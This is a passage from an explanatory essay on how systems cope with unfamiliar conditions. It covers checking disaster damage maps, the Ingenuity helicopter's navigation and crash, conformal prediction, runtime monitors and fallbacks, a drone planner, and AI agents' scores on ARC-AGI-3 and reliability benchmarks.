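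When a map is better, 100 labels leave more doubt about its recall, the share of damaged buildings it found. Suppose a map flags 4,000 buildings as damaged and leaves 22,280 unflagged. An analyst labels 50 of the flagged buildings and finds 45 damaged, then labels 50 of the unflagged ones and finds one damaged. The map has found roughly 3,600 damaged buildings, and the best guess is that it has missed about 450. But the confidence interval for one in 50 runs from 0.4% to 10.5%, so the map could have missed anywhere from 80 to 2,300, and its recall could be anywhere from 61% to 98%. If the analyst labels 400 unflagged buildings and finds eight damaged, the range narrows to between 230 and 870 missed. Most of the labeling effort should therefore go into buildings that the map marks as undamaged, which practitioners tend not to check.

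The sample has to be spread over the whole area. Hasan and Yeum found that a model's errors cluster in space, so ten neighbouring houses provide less information than ten scattered ones. If errors within a block have a correlation of 0.25, ten blocks of ten houses provide about as much information as 31 scattered houses. If smoke or cloud hides some streets, the result applies only to the visible ones.

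More labels don't help with damage that the images can't show. If a flooded house looks intact from above, the analyst and the model will both label it undamaged, and the model's label will count as correct in the sample. At that point, a few ground visits would be more useful than several hundred more labels from the same satellite image.

Local labels can also improve the map. With 50 damaged buildings labelled in each area, Wang and colleagues raised the F1 score at the Eaton Fire from nearly zero to 93%, and at the Palisades Fire to 83%. With 400 labels, the Palisades score rose to 92%. The result depends heavily on the training method, as ordinary training on 25 damaged and 25 undamaged buildings reached only 53% at the Eaton Fire. Finding 50 damaged buildings there by random sampling would take about 350 labels, but analysts can go straight to the burnt streets. Labels chosen that way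 are fine for training but would give a biased estimate of accuracy, so analysts should keep the random sample separate and use it to test the adapted map rather than the original.

An agency could therefore adapt a model and check it with perhaps three hours of labelling. The random sample can also correct a total, such as the number of damaged houses in a district. Agencies need totals like this to estimate debris. The sample can't confirm the grade of a house outside it, so a decision to demolish one still requires someone to inspect it in person.

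## The Mars helicopter Ingenuity and how a machine can notice unfamiliar conditions

An analyst can spend a few hours checking a damage map, but a machine in flight may have only a few seconds to respond, without human help. NASA's helicopter Ingenuity had to fly without human help because a radio signal takes many minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. It crashed on its 72nd flight, over sand that gave its camera too little to track. Engineers have several ways to build a monitor, a program that checks whether a system is still in conditions it can handle. Ingenuity had some monitors, with mixed results.

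### How Ingenuity navigated

Ingenuity weighed 1.8 kg and reached Mars with the Perseverance rover in 2021. NASA planned up to five test flights over 30 days. JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the helicopter, reports in *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) that Ingenuity kept flying for almost three years and covered more than 30 times the planned distance.

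Mars has no satellite navigation and no strong magnetic field for a compass, so the helicopter had to work out its own motion. Grip, Lam and colleagues, in *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, describe the method:

1. Before take-off, a sensor measured the helicopter's tilt.
2. In flight, accelerometers and gyroscopes measured changes in motion, and the software added them up to estimate speed, position and tilt.
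3. A laser measured the distance to the ground, which corrected the estimates of height and vertical speed.
4. A camera pointing straight down took 30 pictures a second. The software divided a reference picture into nine tiles and picked up to 28 high-contrast corners in each, such as the edges of pebbles.
5. The software looked for the same corners in the next pictures and compared their positions with where they should have been if the estimated motion was right. It used the difference to correct the estimate.

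The camera mattered because small errors in the second step build up. If the estimated tilt is wrong by one degree, the software counts about 3.7 × sin 1° = 0.065 m/s² of Mars's gravity as sideways acceleration. After eight seconds without a correction, the estimated horizontal speed is wrong by about 0.5 m/s, the highest horizontal speed the landing gear had to withstand. The laser can't correct this error, because it measures only the distance to the ground.

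The method assumes that the corners lie on roughly flat ground with a known slope and that there are enough of them.

### Flat ground and textured ground

The team knew that the navigation software assumed flat ground. NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* describes how they prepared for a July 2021 flight that had to cross an eroded crater. Engineers simulated the flight in detail, slowed the helicopter where it dipped into the crater, and chose a landing area with a 50-metre radius. Ingenuity landed 47 metres from its centre. Delaune (2021), in *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters*, puts the navigation error at 38.5 metres, or about 6% of the distance flown, the worst of the first 13 flights. But the speed estimates stayed accurate, so the helicopter still flew smoothly.

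Ground with little texture was more dangerous for Ingenuity than uneven ground. Uneven ground mainly caused errors in its estimated position, which were tolerable if the landing area was large. Bare ground deprived it of its only measurement of horizontal speed, which it needed to land safely. Before launch, Grip and colleagues simulated 247 flights with random variations in wind, terrain and ground texture, and every touchdown met the requirements. They deliberately included more varied terrain than they expected, but they were expecting a short demonstration at a carefully chosen site.

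The last three flights took place within four weeks, in a region of steep sand ripples. On Flight 70, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). SpaceNews quotes chief engineer Travis Brown as saying that navigation was "starting to struggle" on that flight but was still within the team's past experience.

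Flight 71 ended in an emergency landing after 71 of the planned 358 metres (Digital Trends, 2024). The helicopter hit the ground with a horizontal speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times the design limit, but appeared undamaged. Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to establish the helicopter's location. About 20 seconds after take-off, as Ingenuity began its descent, the software could no longer find enough corners to track. About 12 seconds later, the helicopter touched down on the slope of a sand ripple while moving sideways too fast.

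In CBS News' *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs*, pilot Håvard Grip says the slope, probably the steepest of any landing, whipped the helicopter round to align with it, and the bending force broke the stiff, fast-spinning blades. Engineers had first suspected that the rotors struck the sand. The investigators consider Grip's explanation the most likely, but they had little data from the last moments. Fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 may have contributed.

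### What the first 71 flights could reveal

Ingenuity had survived 71 flights before its last. By the rule of three, the chance of losing it on the next flight was below about 4%, provided that flight was like the earlier ones. But most of the earlier flights were over ground with plenty of rocks. Flights 70 and 71 provided almost all the evidence about flying over wide stretches of bare sand, and Flight 71 had already gone badly wrong. The weakness therefore showed up before the crash, but only in those two flights, which would barely affect an overall count of successes.

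Ingenuity had also exceeded its design limits many times without harm. By December 2021, according to Delaune's figures, it had flown at 12 metres instead of 5, covered 625 metres in one flight instead of 300, and stayed up for 170 seconds instead of 90. These flights were good evidence of margin in height, range and endurance, but not of an ability to handle ground with little texture. Still, anyone who had watched the helicopter beat its specifications for years might easily have expected it to cope with sand too.

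The team had a reassuring precedent for the hop on Flight 72, because a similar hop to find the helicopter's position had gone well after an emergency landing on Flight 53. But a timing fault caused the Flight 53 emergency, while the terrain caused the one on Flight 71, and Flight 72 started from the same region. The team had no easy alternative, since any flight out of the area had to begin over sand. Leaving Ingenuity on the ground would have kept it intact but ended its work as a scout.

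### Assumption checks, novelty scores and disagreement

The simplest monitor checks a written assumption. Ingenuity's software selected up to 252 corners in each reference picture, and counting them would take very little computation. Suppose tests show that the speed estimate is good enough for landing as long as the software can track at least 60 corners. A monitor could then warn when the count falls to 120 and trigger a response at 60. The thresholds should be based on the accuracy a landing needs rather than on the conditions earlier flights survived, because a flight within past experience, such as Flight 70, may still have been close to failing.

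The flat-ground assumption can be checked in a similar way. The software already discarded corners whose movement didn't fit a flat surface, so a rising share of discarded corners would be a warning. For a single sensor reading, engineers often calculate

d = |measured value − predicted value| ÷ σ

where σ is the usual size of the difference, and reject the reading if d is too large. Delaune describes a test of newer navigation software in which the laser hit a street light seven metres tall. If σ were 0.2 metres, a reading seven metres off would give d = 35. The software rejected it, and the position estimate was unaffected. But if the drone had flown over a large flat roof, the same check would have rejected one correct reading after another. After a long run of rejections, the prediction is a likelier culprit than the laser.

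These checks cover only the assumptions that engineers have listed. A novelty score is meant to catch the rest. The monitor reduces each input to a set of numbers and measures how far they lie from the training examples, for instance by the distance to the tenth-nearest one. If the alarm threshold is the score that 1% of familiar pictures exceed, a camera taking 30 pictures a second will produce about 18 false alarms a minute in familiar conditions. The monitor would therefore have to wait for a run of alarms, which delays its response.

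A novelty score also doesn't measure danger. Bright blue boulders would be extremely novel on Mars but very easy to track. Smooth sand is harder to track, but it appears between the rocks in ordinary pictures, so a picture full of it might not look especially novel.

Another approach is to run several models on the same input and treat disagreement as a warning. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and the damage models at the Palisades Fire did not. For a helicopter, comparing different physical measurements would be more useful than comparing similar programs. A small Doppler radar, for example, could measure horizontal speed without visible corners, though even a few extra grams matter on a 1.8 kg aircraft.

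### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around its next answer, so that the range contains the truth with a chosen probability. It can be used with any model, even if nobody understands how the model works.

As an invented example, suppose engineers fly a helicopter 19 times and use an external tracking system to measure its true sideways speed just before landing. The errors in the helicopter's own estimates, in cm/s and sorted by size, are

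2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 23, 27, 35

Write n for the number of flights and 1 − α for the chosen probability. For 90%, α is 0.1. The engineers calculate

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

which is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and take the 18th smallest error, 27 cm/s. On the next flight, the range is the helicopter's estimate plus or minus 27. If the estimate is 15 cm/s, the range runs from −12 to 42, where a minus sign means movement the other way. All of it is within Ingenuity's limit of 50 cm/s, so the helicopter may land. If the estimate is 30 cm/s, the range reaches 57, and the helicopter should slow down first.

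The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) also applies to separate groups of cases. If the new flight and the 19 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 flights is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. For 18 of those ranks, it is no larger than the 18th smallest old error, so the range contains the true speed with probability 18/20, or 90%.

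The method needs at least nine flights to give a finite 90% range. With only five flights, the number in Ingenuity's original plan, k would be 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, rounded up to 6. There is no sixth error, so the range would be infinitely wide.

The 90% is an average over all conditions. If nine flights in ten cross rocks and one crosses sand, the range could be right 95% of the time over rocks and only 45% over sand, and still average 90%. Weather ensembles have the same problem when they are well calibrated over all temperatures but not for record temperatures. Engineers can calibrate the range separately for each type of ground, as the group-wise version does, but then they need enough flights over sand.

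### How far a 90% guarantee can fall

After a change of conditions, the old and new flights are no longer exchangeable. Let P again be the old mix of conditions and Q the new one. The total variation distance between them is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. "The range contains the true value" is one such event, so its probability can't fall by more than this distance:

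probability under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q)

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives this limit on the loss. Suppose 90% of the test flights crossed rocks and 10% crossed sand, but in use 20% cross rocks and 80% cross sand. If nothing else has changed, the distance is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the guarantee falls from 90% to 20%.

| Range contains the true speed | Over rocks | Over sand | Old mix | New mix |
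|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are equally large on both | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Errors are larger over sand | 95% | 45% | 90% | 55% |
| Every range over sand is too narrow | 100% | 0% | 90% | 20% |

All three cases look the same in the old mix unless someone sorts the flights by terrain. If the test flights crossed only rocks and all later flights cross only sand, the distance is 1 and the guarantee disappears.

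*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* points out that estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the probabilities in both mixes. The bound can also be much too pessimistic. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the bound guarantees nothing, while a different measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, still yields a valid 90% range. This distance depends only on the sizes of the errors. It is the largest gap, across all possible sizes, between the share of old errors below a given size and the share of new errors below it. If that gap is 6 percentage points, a 90% range is still right at least 84% of the time, and engineers who want 90% can ask for 96%. But to measure the gap they need some errors from the new conditions, which requires knowing the true speeds on some flights over sand.

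*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) instead gives less weight to past cases that are likely to differ from the present one. For a helicopter heading for dunes, the method could give its few flights over sand more weight than its many flights over rock. The range would usually become wider because it would be based on fewer flights. Ingenuity had made hardly any flights over such sand, so no choice of weights would have helped much.

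### Limits on learning to detect novelty

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that, in some settings, a machine cannot learn from its ordinary data to recognise everything that isn't ordinary.

Suppose a helicopter has learned from 10,000 pictures of ordinary terrain and now photographs a kind of ripple that appears in none of them. The ripples could be an ordinary but rare part of the terrain it can handle, or they could be something new. The 10,000 pictures could be exactly the same either way, so a rule learned from them alone would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one.

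Detection also cannot be perfect when a novel condition can produce the same picture as a familiar one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even when novel and familiar pictures never overlap.

The theorems rule out a universal detector that needs no assumptions about what it must detect. Both works also identify conditions in which detection can be learned, so monitors can still be useful. An engineer who knows that the camera needs corners has information that the 10,000 pictures don't contain, and can use it to build a good detector for that one danger.

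### Handing over to a simpler controller

Detecting a problem helps only if the machine can then do something safer. In runtime assurance, a complex controller does the normal work, and a simple one takes over when a monitor detects a problem. Engineers then need to thoroughly verify only the monitor and the simple controller. If the simple controller can bring the machine to safety from every state in a certain set, and the monitor always switches before the machine leaves that set, the machine stays safe whatever the complex controller does.

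Much depends on the timing. Suppose a drone flies at 7 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to switch controllers, and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs

7 × 0.2 + 7² ÷ (2 × 2) = 13.7 metres

to stop. A monitor that correctly detects a wall ten metres ahead has fired too late.

Similarly, if Ingenuity's flight computer missed 50 consecutive updates from the navigation computer, a tenth of a second's worth, it switched to a simpler estimate based on the motion sensors and the laser, and began an emergency landing. Grip and colleagues explain that the helicopter had no "true safe mode" because it was unstable without constant control and could stay in the air only briefly.

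Ingenuity's emergency landing worked well on Flight 53. According to NASA's *The Long Wait*, the camera's images went out of sync with the motion sensor data in a way that nobody had observed in 52 flights or years of ground tests. A monitor detected the mismatch, and Ingenuity landed immediately and unharmed. The monitor checked for the mismatch itself, so engineers did not have to foresee what would cause it.

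On Flight 6, a related fault had lasted much longer. Fierce Sensors' *Ingenuity Mars copter survives 6th flight glitch, lands safely* reports that losing one picture gave all later pictures the wrong timestamps. Because pictures kept arriving, a check for missing data would have found nothing wrong after that first loss. The software kept making corrections based on the mistimed pictures, and the helicopter swung by up to 20 degrees before it landed safely.

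Fallbacks can have their own faults. A software update in October 2022 let Ingenuity move its landing spot away from hazards, including during emergency landings. A month before Flight 53, the team discovered that this combination could destroy the helicopter and changed its procedures to prevent that. Without the new procedures, the emergency landing that saved Ingenuity on that flight might have wrecked it.

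### When a monitor makes things worse

Let r be the failure rate of the complex controller on its own, m the share of those failures that the monitor misses, f the share of otherwise successful uses in which it fires needlessly, and c the chance that the fallback itself fails. If the fallback's failures are independent of everything else, the overall failure rate becomes

r[m + (1 − m)c] + (1 − r)fc

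The first part covers uses that would have failed anyway, and the second covers the harm from false alarms. Suppose the failure rates are the invented ones used earlier, 1 in 100,000 in known conditions and 1 in 5 in novel ones. Suppose also that the monitor misses 10% of coming failures and raises false alarms in 1% of successful uses in known conditions and 10% in novel ones.

| Chance that the fallback fails | Failure rate in known conditions | Failure rate in novel conditions |
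|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 15% |
| 80% | 1 in 125 | 23% |

With a good fallback, the monitor cuts failures in novel conditions by a factor of six but makes failures in known conditions about 50 times more common. It therefore raises the overall failure rate if only one use in 100,000 is novel, but lowers it from 10% to under 2% if a disaster makes half of all uses novel. With a poor fallback, the monitor raises the overall failure rate in both cases.

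Grip and colleagues reserved Ingenuity's emergency landings for serious problems, such as a persistent loss of sensor data, because the ground below might be less suitable than the planned landing site. A lift that responds to problems by stopping at the nearest floor can use a much more sensitive monitor, since stopping delays its passengers by only a minute.

### A drone with a conditional guarantee

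A system can also plan for possible trouble. SANDO, a flight planner from MIT, does this for drones that fly among moving obstacles without a map. New Atlas' *MIT's drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* reports that lead developer Kota Kondo became interested in such robots after watching the response to the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2026), in *SANDO*, describe how it works. The drone detects and tracks moving obstacles with a laser scanner or depth camera. SANDO then divides the next part of the flight into short intervals and surrounds each obstacle with a buffer that grows from one interval to the next. Leaving out some detail, the buffer extends from the obstacle's estimated centre in each direction by

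h + vt + e + d

where h is half the obstacle's width, v its assumed top speed, t the time ahead, e the largest error in its estimated position, and d the drone's own half-width. SANDO looks for a path that stays outside every buffer at every moment. Many earlier planners only penalise paths that come too close, or check for collisions only at separate points in time.

The choice of v is a compromise between safety and the drone's ability to find a path. Suppose h is 0.3 metres, v is 1 m/s, e is 0.1 metres and d is 0.2 metres. The buffer extends 1.1 metres for a prediction half a second ahead and 2.6 metres for one two seconds ahead. If the obstacle can move at 2 m/s, it might be two metres outside the buffer after two seconds. Setting v to 2 m/s would cover this, but the two-second buffer would then extend 4.6 metres each way, and the drone might find no path through a narrow tunnel.

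The proof doesn't cover obstacles that move faster than the assumed top speed, but they won't necessarily cause a collision, since SANDO typically replanned every 18 to 36 milliseconds with new observations in the hardware tests. The paper's conditions also include limits on the obstacles' size, the error in their estimated positions, and how far the drone strays from its planned path, although Kondo told New Atlas that the planner needs only the obstacles' top speed. The guarantee covers one planning period at a time, and Kondo and colleagues say that ensuring a safe plan will always exist in the next period is an open problem.

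The drone made 12 flights among moving obstacles and six among stationary ones, all without a collision. Twelve flights without a collision are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 22% per flight, so most of the confidence has to come from the proof. The flights mainly test whether the proof's assumptions hold on a real drone with real sensors. They can't show whether the assumptions would hold in a damaged building, where a falling brick would exceed 1 m/s after about a tenth of a second.

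### Unforeseen dangers and unsafe stops

SANDO's tracker already estimates how obstacles move, so a monitor could easily warn when one exceeds the assumed speed. It could not warn about a cable too thin for the sensors to detect, because the tracker would have no record of it. Checking effects as well as causes helps, as it did on Flight 53. But somebody still has to choose which effects to measure, and some dangers have no measurable effect until it is too late to respond.

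Even if a monitor detects a problem in time, the machine still needs a safe fallback. If SANDO finds no new path, the drone follows its previous one, and if it has reached the end of that path, it hovers. Hovering is sensible in an empty room, but it doesn't protect the drone from an object moving towards it, and the battery limits how long the drone can hover. Stopping can also obstruct other people, as the stalled robotaxis did.

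On Flight 71, Ingenuity detected that it had lost an accurate measurement of its horizontal speed and carried out an emergency landing. But the landing, like normal flight, depended on that measurement, and the helicopter hit the ground at five times the permitted horizontal speed. The simpler estimate, available if the navigation computer failed, would not have helped because it doesn't use the camera.

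One remedy is to enlarge the operating domain. Cosmos Observatory describes NASA-funded software, tested on drones in California's Dumont Dunes, for tracking ground with very few visual features. Another remedy is to choose a fallback that doesn't depend on whatever has just failed. On Flight 71, turning back towards rockier ground might have been safer than landing at once, if a monitor had raised an alarm while the speed estimate was still accurate. Ingenuity didn't have that option on Flight 72, because it took off from sand and could reach only sand.

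## AI agents in environments they have not seen before

An AI agent can learn about an unfamiliar environment while working in it, unlike the Ingenuity helicopter, which flew over sand with the same software it had used over rocks and could not learn from the sand during a flight. An agent is usually a language model that works over many steps towards a goal, such as changing a booking or repairing a program. It chooses an action, observes the result and then chooses the next action. Earlier results become part of its input, so it can use them to work out the environment's rules.

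### Robustness and adaptation

A robust system works in a new environment without changing, while an adaptive one may do badly at first and then improve with experience. When a clinic takes over an office block, an adaptive lift controller parks its cars on the wrong floors for a few days until it learns how the new occupants use the lifts. A robust controller does acceptably from the first morning, perhaps because it spreads its cars evenly over the floors and doesn't rely on any pattern of use.

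Suppose a robust system fails at 5% of its tasks in a new environment and never improves. An adaptive system fails at its first task there with probability 1/2, at its second with probability 1/4, and so on. After n tasks, the robust system has failed n/20 times on average, and the adaptive one

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

times, which is always less than one. The robust system is ahead for about the first 20 tasks, but after 200 it has failed ten times and the adaptive one only once. This assumes that the adaptive system survives its early failures and receives some signal that it has failed. A helicopter on Mars may not survive the first one, and an ambulance service can't use its first patients as practice.

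### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops tests of general intelligence for AI, describes a direct test of adaptation in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games, each shown as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but isn't told how to play or what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so outside knowledge helps little. An easy first level introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

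Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two people finished on their first attempt. This is why it says humans can solve 100% of the games, although few individuals could solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

For each level that an agent completes, the score is

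(h ÷ a)²

where h is the number of actions a fairly good first-time human player needed and a is the number the agent took. An unfinished level scores zero, and there is a small, capped bonus for beating the human. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth a weight of 5/15. An agent that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions therefore scores 25%. An agent that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, although it never finishes a game.

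When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score on its hidden games was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With those features and at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

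An agent could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human, or by playing many games as well as people do and getting stuck in the rest. ARC Prize's observations favour the second explanation. Once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Getting stuck in a game is obvious because the level doesn't end, but few tasks in an emergency give such a clear signal.

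### What the harness contributes

A language model produces text in response to text and, by itself, keeps nothing between requests. The software around it, called a harness, sends it each new observation, controls how much of the history to include, and carries out the action the model chooses. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses that differ mainly in memory. The Standard harness passes on the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long histories, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

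| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest with the Standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%. With the Standard harness, Astra scored half as much at the low-effort setting as at the no-effort setting.

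TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted the main point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says it is fair to use general-purpose settings that are open to all customers, but he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark.

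The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an earlier ARC Prize analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The models repeatedly mistook unknown games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 interpreted a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted its actions on the wrong rules. The harness may have caused some of this confusion, because a model that loses its reasoning after each move must interpret the game afresh every time. Still, mistaking a new environment for a familiar one is a serious danger for any adaptive system, because the agent then has no reason to explore. A novelty detector that looks only for strange inputs may not help.

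A published score therefore measures a model and its harness together. A relief agency that connects Astra to its own dispatch software, which deletes old messages to save space, should not expect the performance behind the 99.9%. A report of a collapsed bridge from the first morning might still matter on the third day, after the software has deleted it. A network failure could also cause the agent to lose information if it has to restart from its written notes. The agency should treat the harness as part of the agent's operating domain and test the agent with the harness it will use in relief operations.

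### How long a new game stays new

Environments become less novel to AI agents as examples of them enter the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened to the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used puzzles made of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received such a puzzle as plain numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The benchmark uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The paper takes this as a strong sign that the training data contained many ARC puzzles.

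Developers can get this result without the hidden puzzles by having a model generate similar ones, checking its solutions automatically, and training it on the solutions that pass. After millions of examples, the model may have already solved a puzzle that closely resembles a hidden one.

To counter this, ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games. It uses another 55 to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaking them, and guards the last 55 more closely for its competition. The hidden games mostly rely on different mechanics from the public ones. The designers also checked that the games were distinct. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

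Results on the public games show why the separation matters. A team at Duke University built a harness while looking at only three of them. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a further one. ARC Prize (2026) mentions a successful competitor who found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the hidden leaderboard.

A hidden set can keep individual games secret, but developers still know what kind of game to expect. Anthropic built Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and The Decoder considers targeted training plausible, though nothing shows that the company trained on the actual games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor.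 Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre, but one private benchmark isn't enough to establish that. Astra may also have been trained on the genre, since OpenAI released it after the format was public.

Even without that doubt, 55 games are a small sample. Astra must have finished every level to score 99.9%, since one unfinished level would have lowered its score by more than 0.1 points. If we treat the games as independent, 55 successes out of 55 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5% on further games of this kind. The result puts no bound on the failure rate in other kinds of environment.

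In disaster planning, training agents in many simulated floods could help prepare them for a real flood by making it less novel, just as training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped a weather model forecast those in another. But good results on further simulated floods would then be weak evidence of how the agents would perform in an earthquake.

### Average success and dependability

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It also estimates the shorter length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. At that length the model still fails one attempt in five, and neither estimate shows whether it fails at the same tasks every time.

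Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this separately. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Two invented agents, each with an average success rate of 60%, show the difference.

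| | Agent A always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks | Agent B has a 60% chance at every task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one success in five tries | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks with five successes in five tries | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

A dispatcher could learn which tasks not to give Agent A. Agent B's failures follow no such pattern, but someone who can reliably recognise a correct result could almost always get one within five tries. In an emergency there may not be time for five tries, and some actions, such as sending the only ambulance, can be tried only once.

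Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. The other has 26 airline customer-service tasks, left after the team excluded 24 with known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, renamed and reformatted data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They measured robustness as accuracy under these changes divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.

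Most agents coped well with the failing tools and altered data, but rewording an instruction hurt some of them considerably. Outcome consistency was modest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent can score high on consistency and robustness while performing badly. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which gives the combined results, the least accurate agent was right only 17% of the time but had an outcome consistency of 0.80 and a robustness of 0.92, because it mostly failed and kept failing when conditions changed.

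The robustness test is also much milder than a disaster. If each call to a tool fails independently with probability 20%, three consecutive attempts all fail only 0.8% of the time, so an agent that retries will do well. In a power cut, repeated calls may all fail for the same reason. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle correlated failures. Rabanser and colleagues want future benchmarks to include larger changes, such as new versions of the software that agents depend on.

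The paper concludes that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. This is partly because robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score and had little room to rise. The newest models tested also predate Astra. But the agents' modest consistency doesn't depend on how the paper combines the scores, and it is a good reason to run an agent several times on the same task before trusting its average.

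High accuracy on such tasks also didn't carry over to new environments. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the two benchmarks was 63% and 80%, according to Princeton's *Agent* profile, but it scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. The scales differ, and the harness probably lowered the ARC-AGI-3 score, but nobody could have predicted that score from the other two.

### Stated confidence on unfamiliar tasks

An agent that can't do a task may still be useful if it signals this beforehand or at least afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. They used these ratings to measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration compares stated confidence with the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

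An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. Real agents show a milder form of this problem. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and the best-calibrated agent in the Princeton tracker was off by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 64 for the worst. But the most accurate agent, which was right 80% of the time, scored only 0.54 on discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. Suppose this agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 20, and a supervisor has time to check 20 results. Checking 20 at random would find four failures on average, and checking the 20 with the lowest confidence would probably find only slightly more.

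*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models on a range of reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. The models' stated confidence therefore falls too little as tasks get harder. Unfamiliar tasks are often hard, so an operator should expect stated confidence to be least accurate when it would be most useful.

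*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three gave figures above the actual success rates. The paper suggests that the cause is structural, because an agent rates an action after committing to it and tends to justify the choice. It still found the figures useful for ranking results. How well the ranking works seems to vary with the task and the model, so operators would have to test it on their own tasks.

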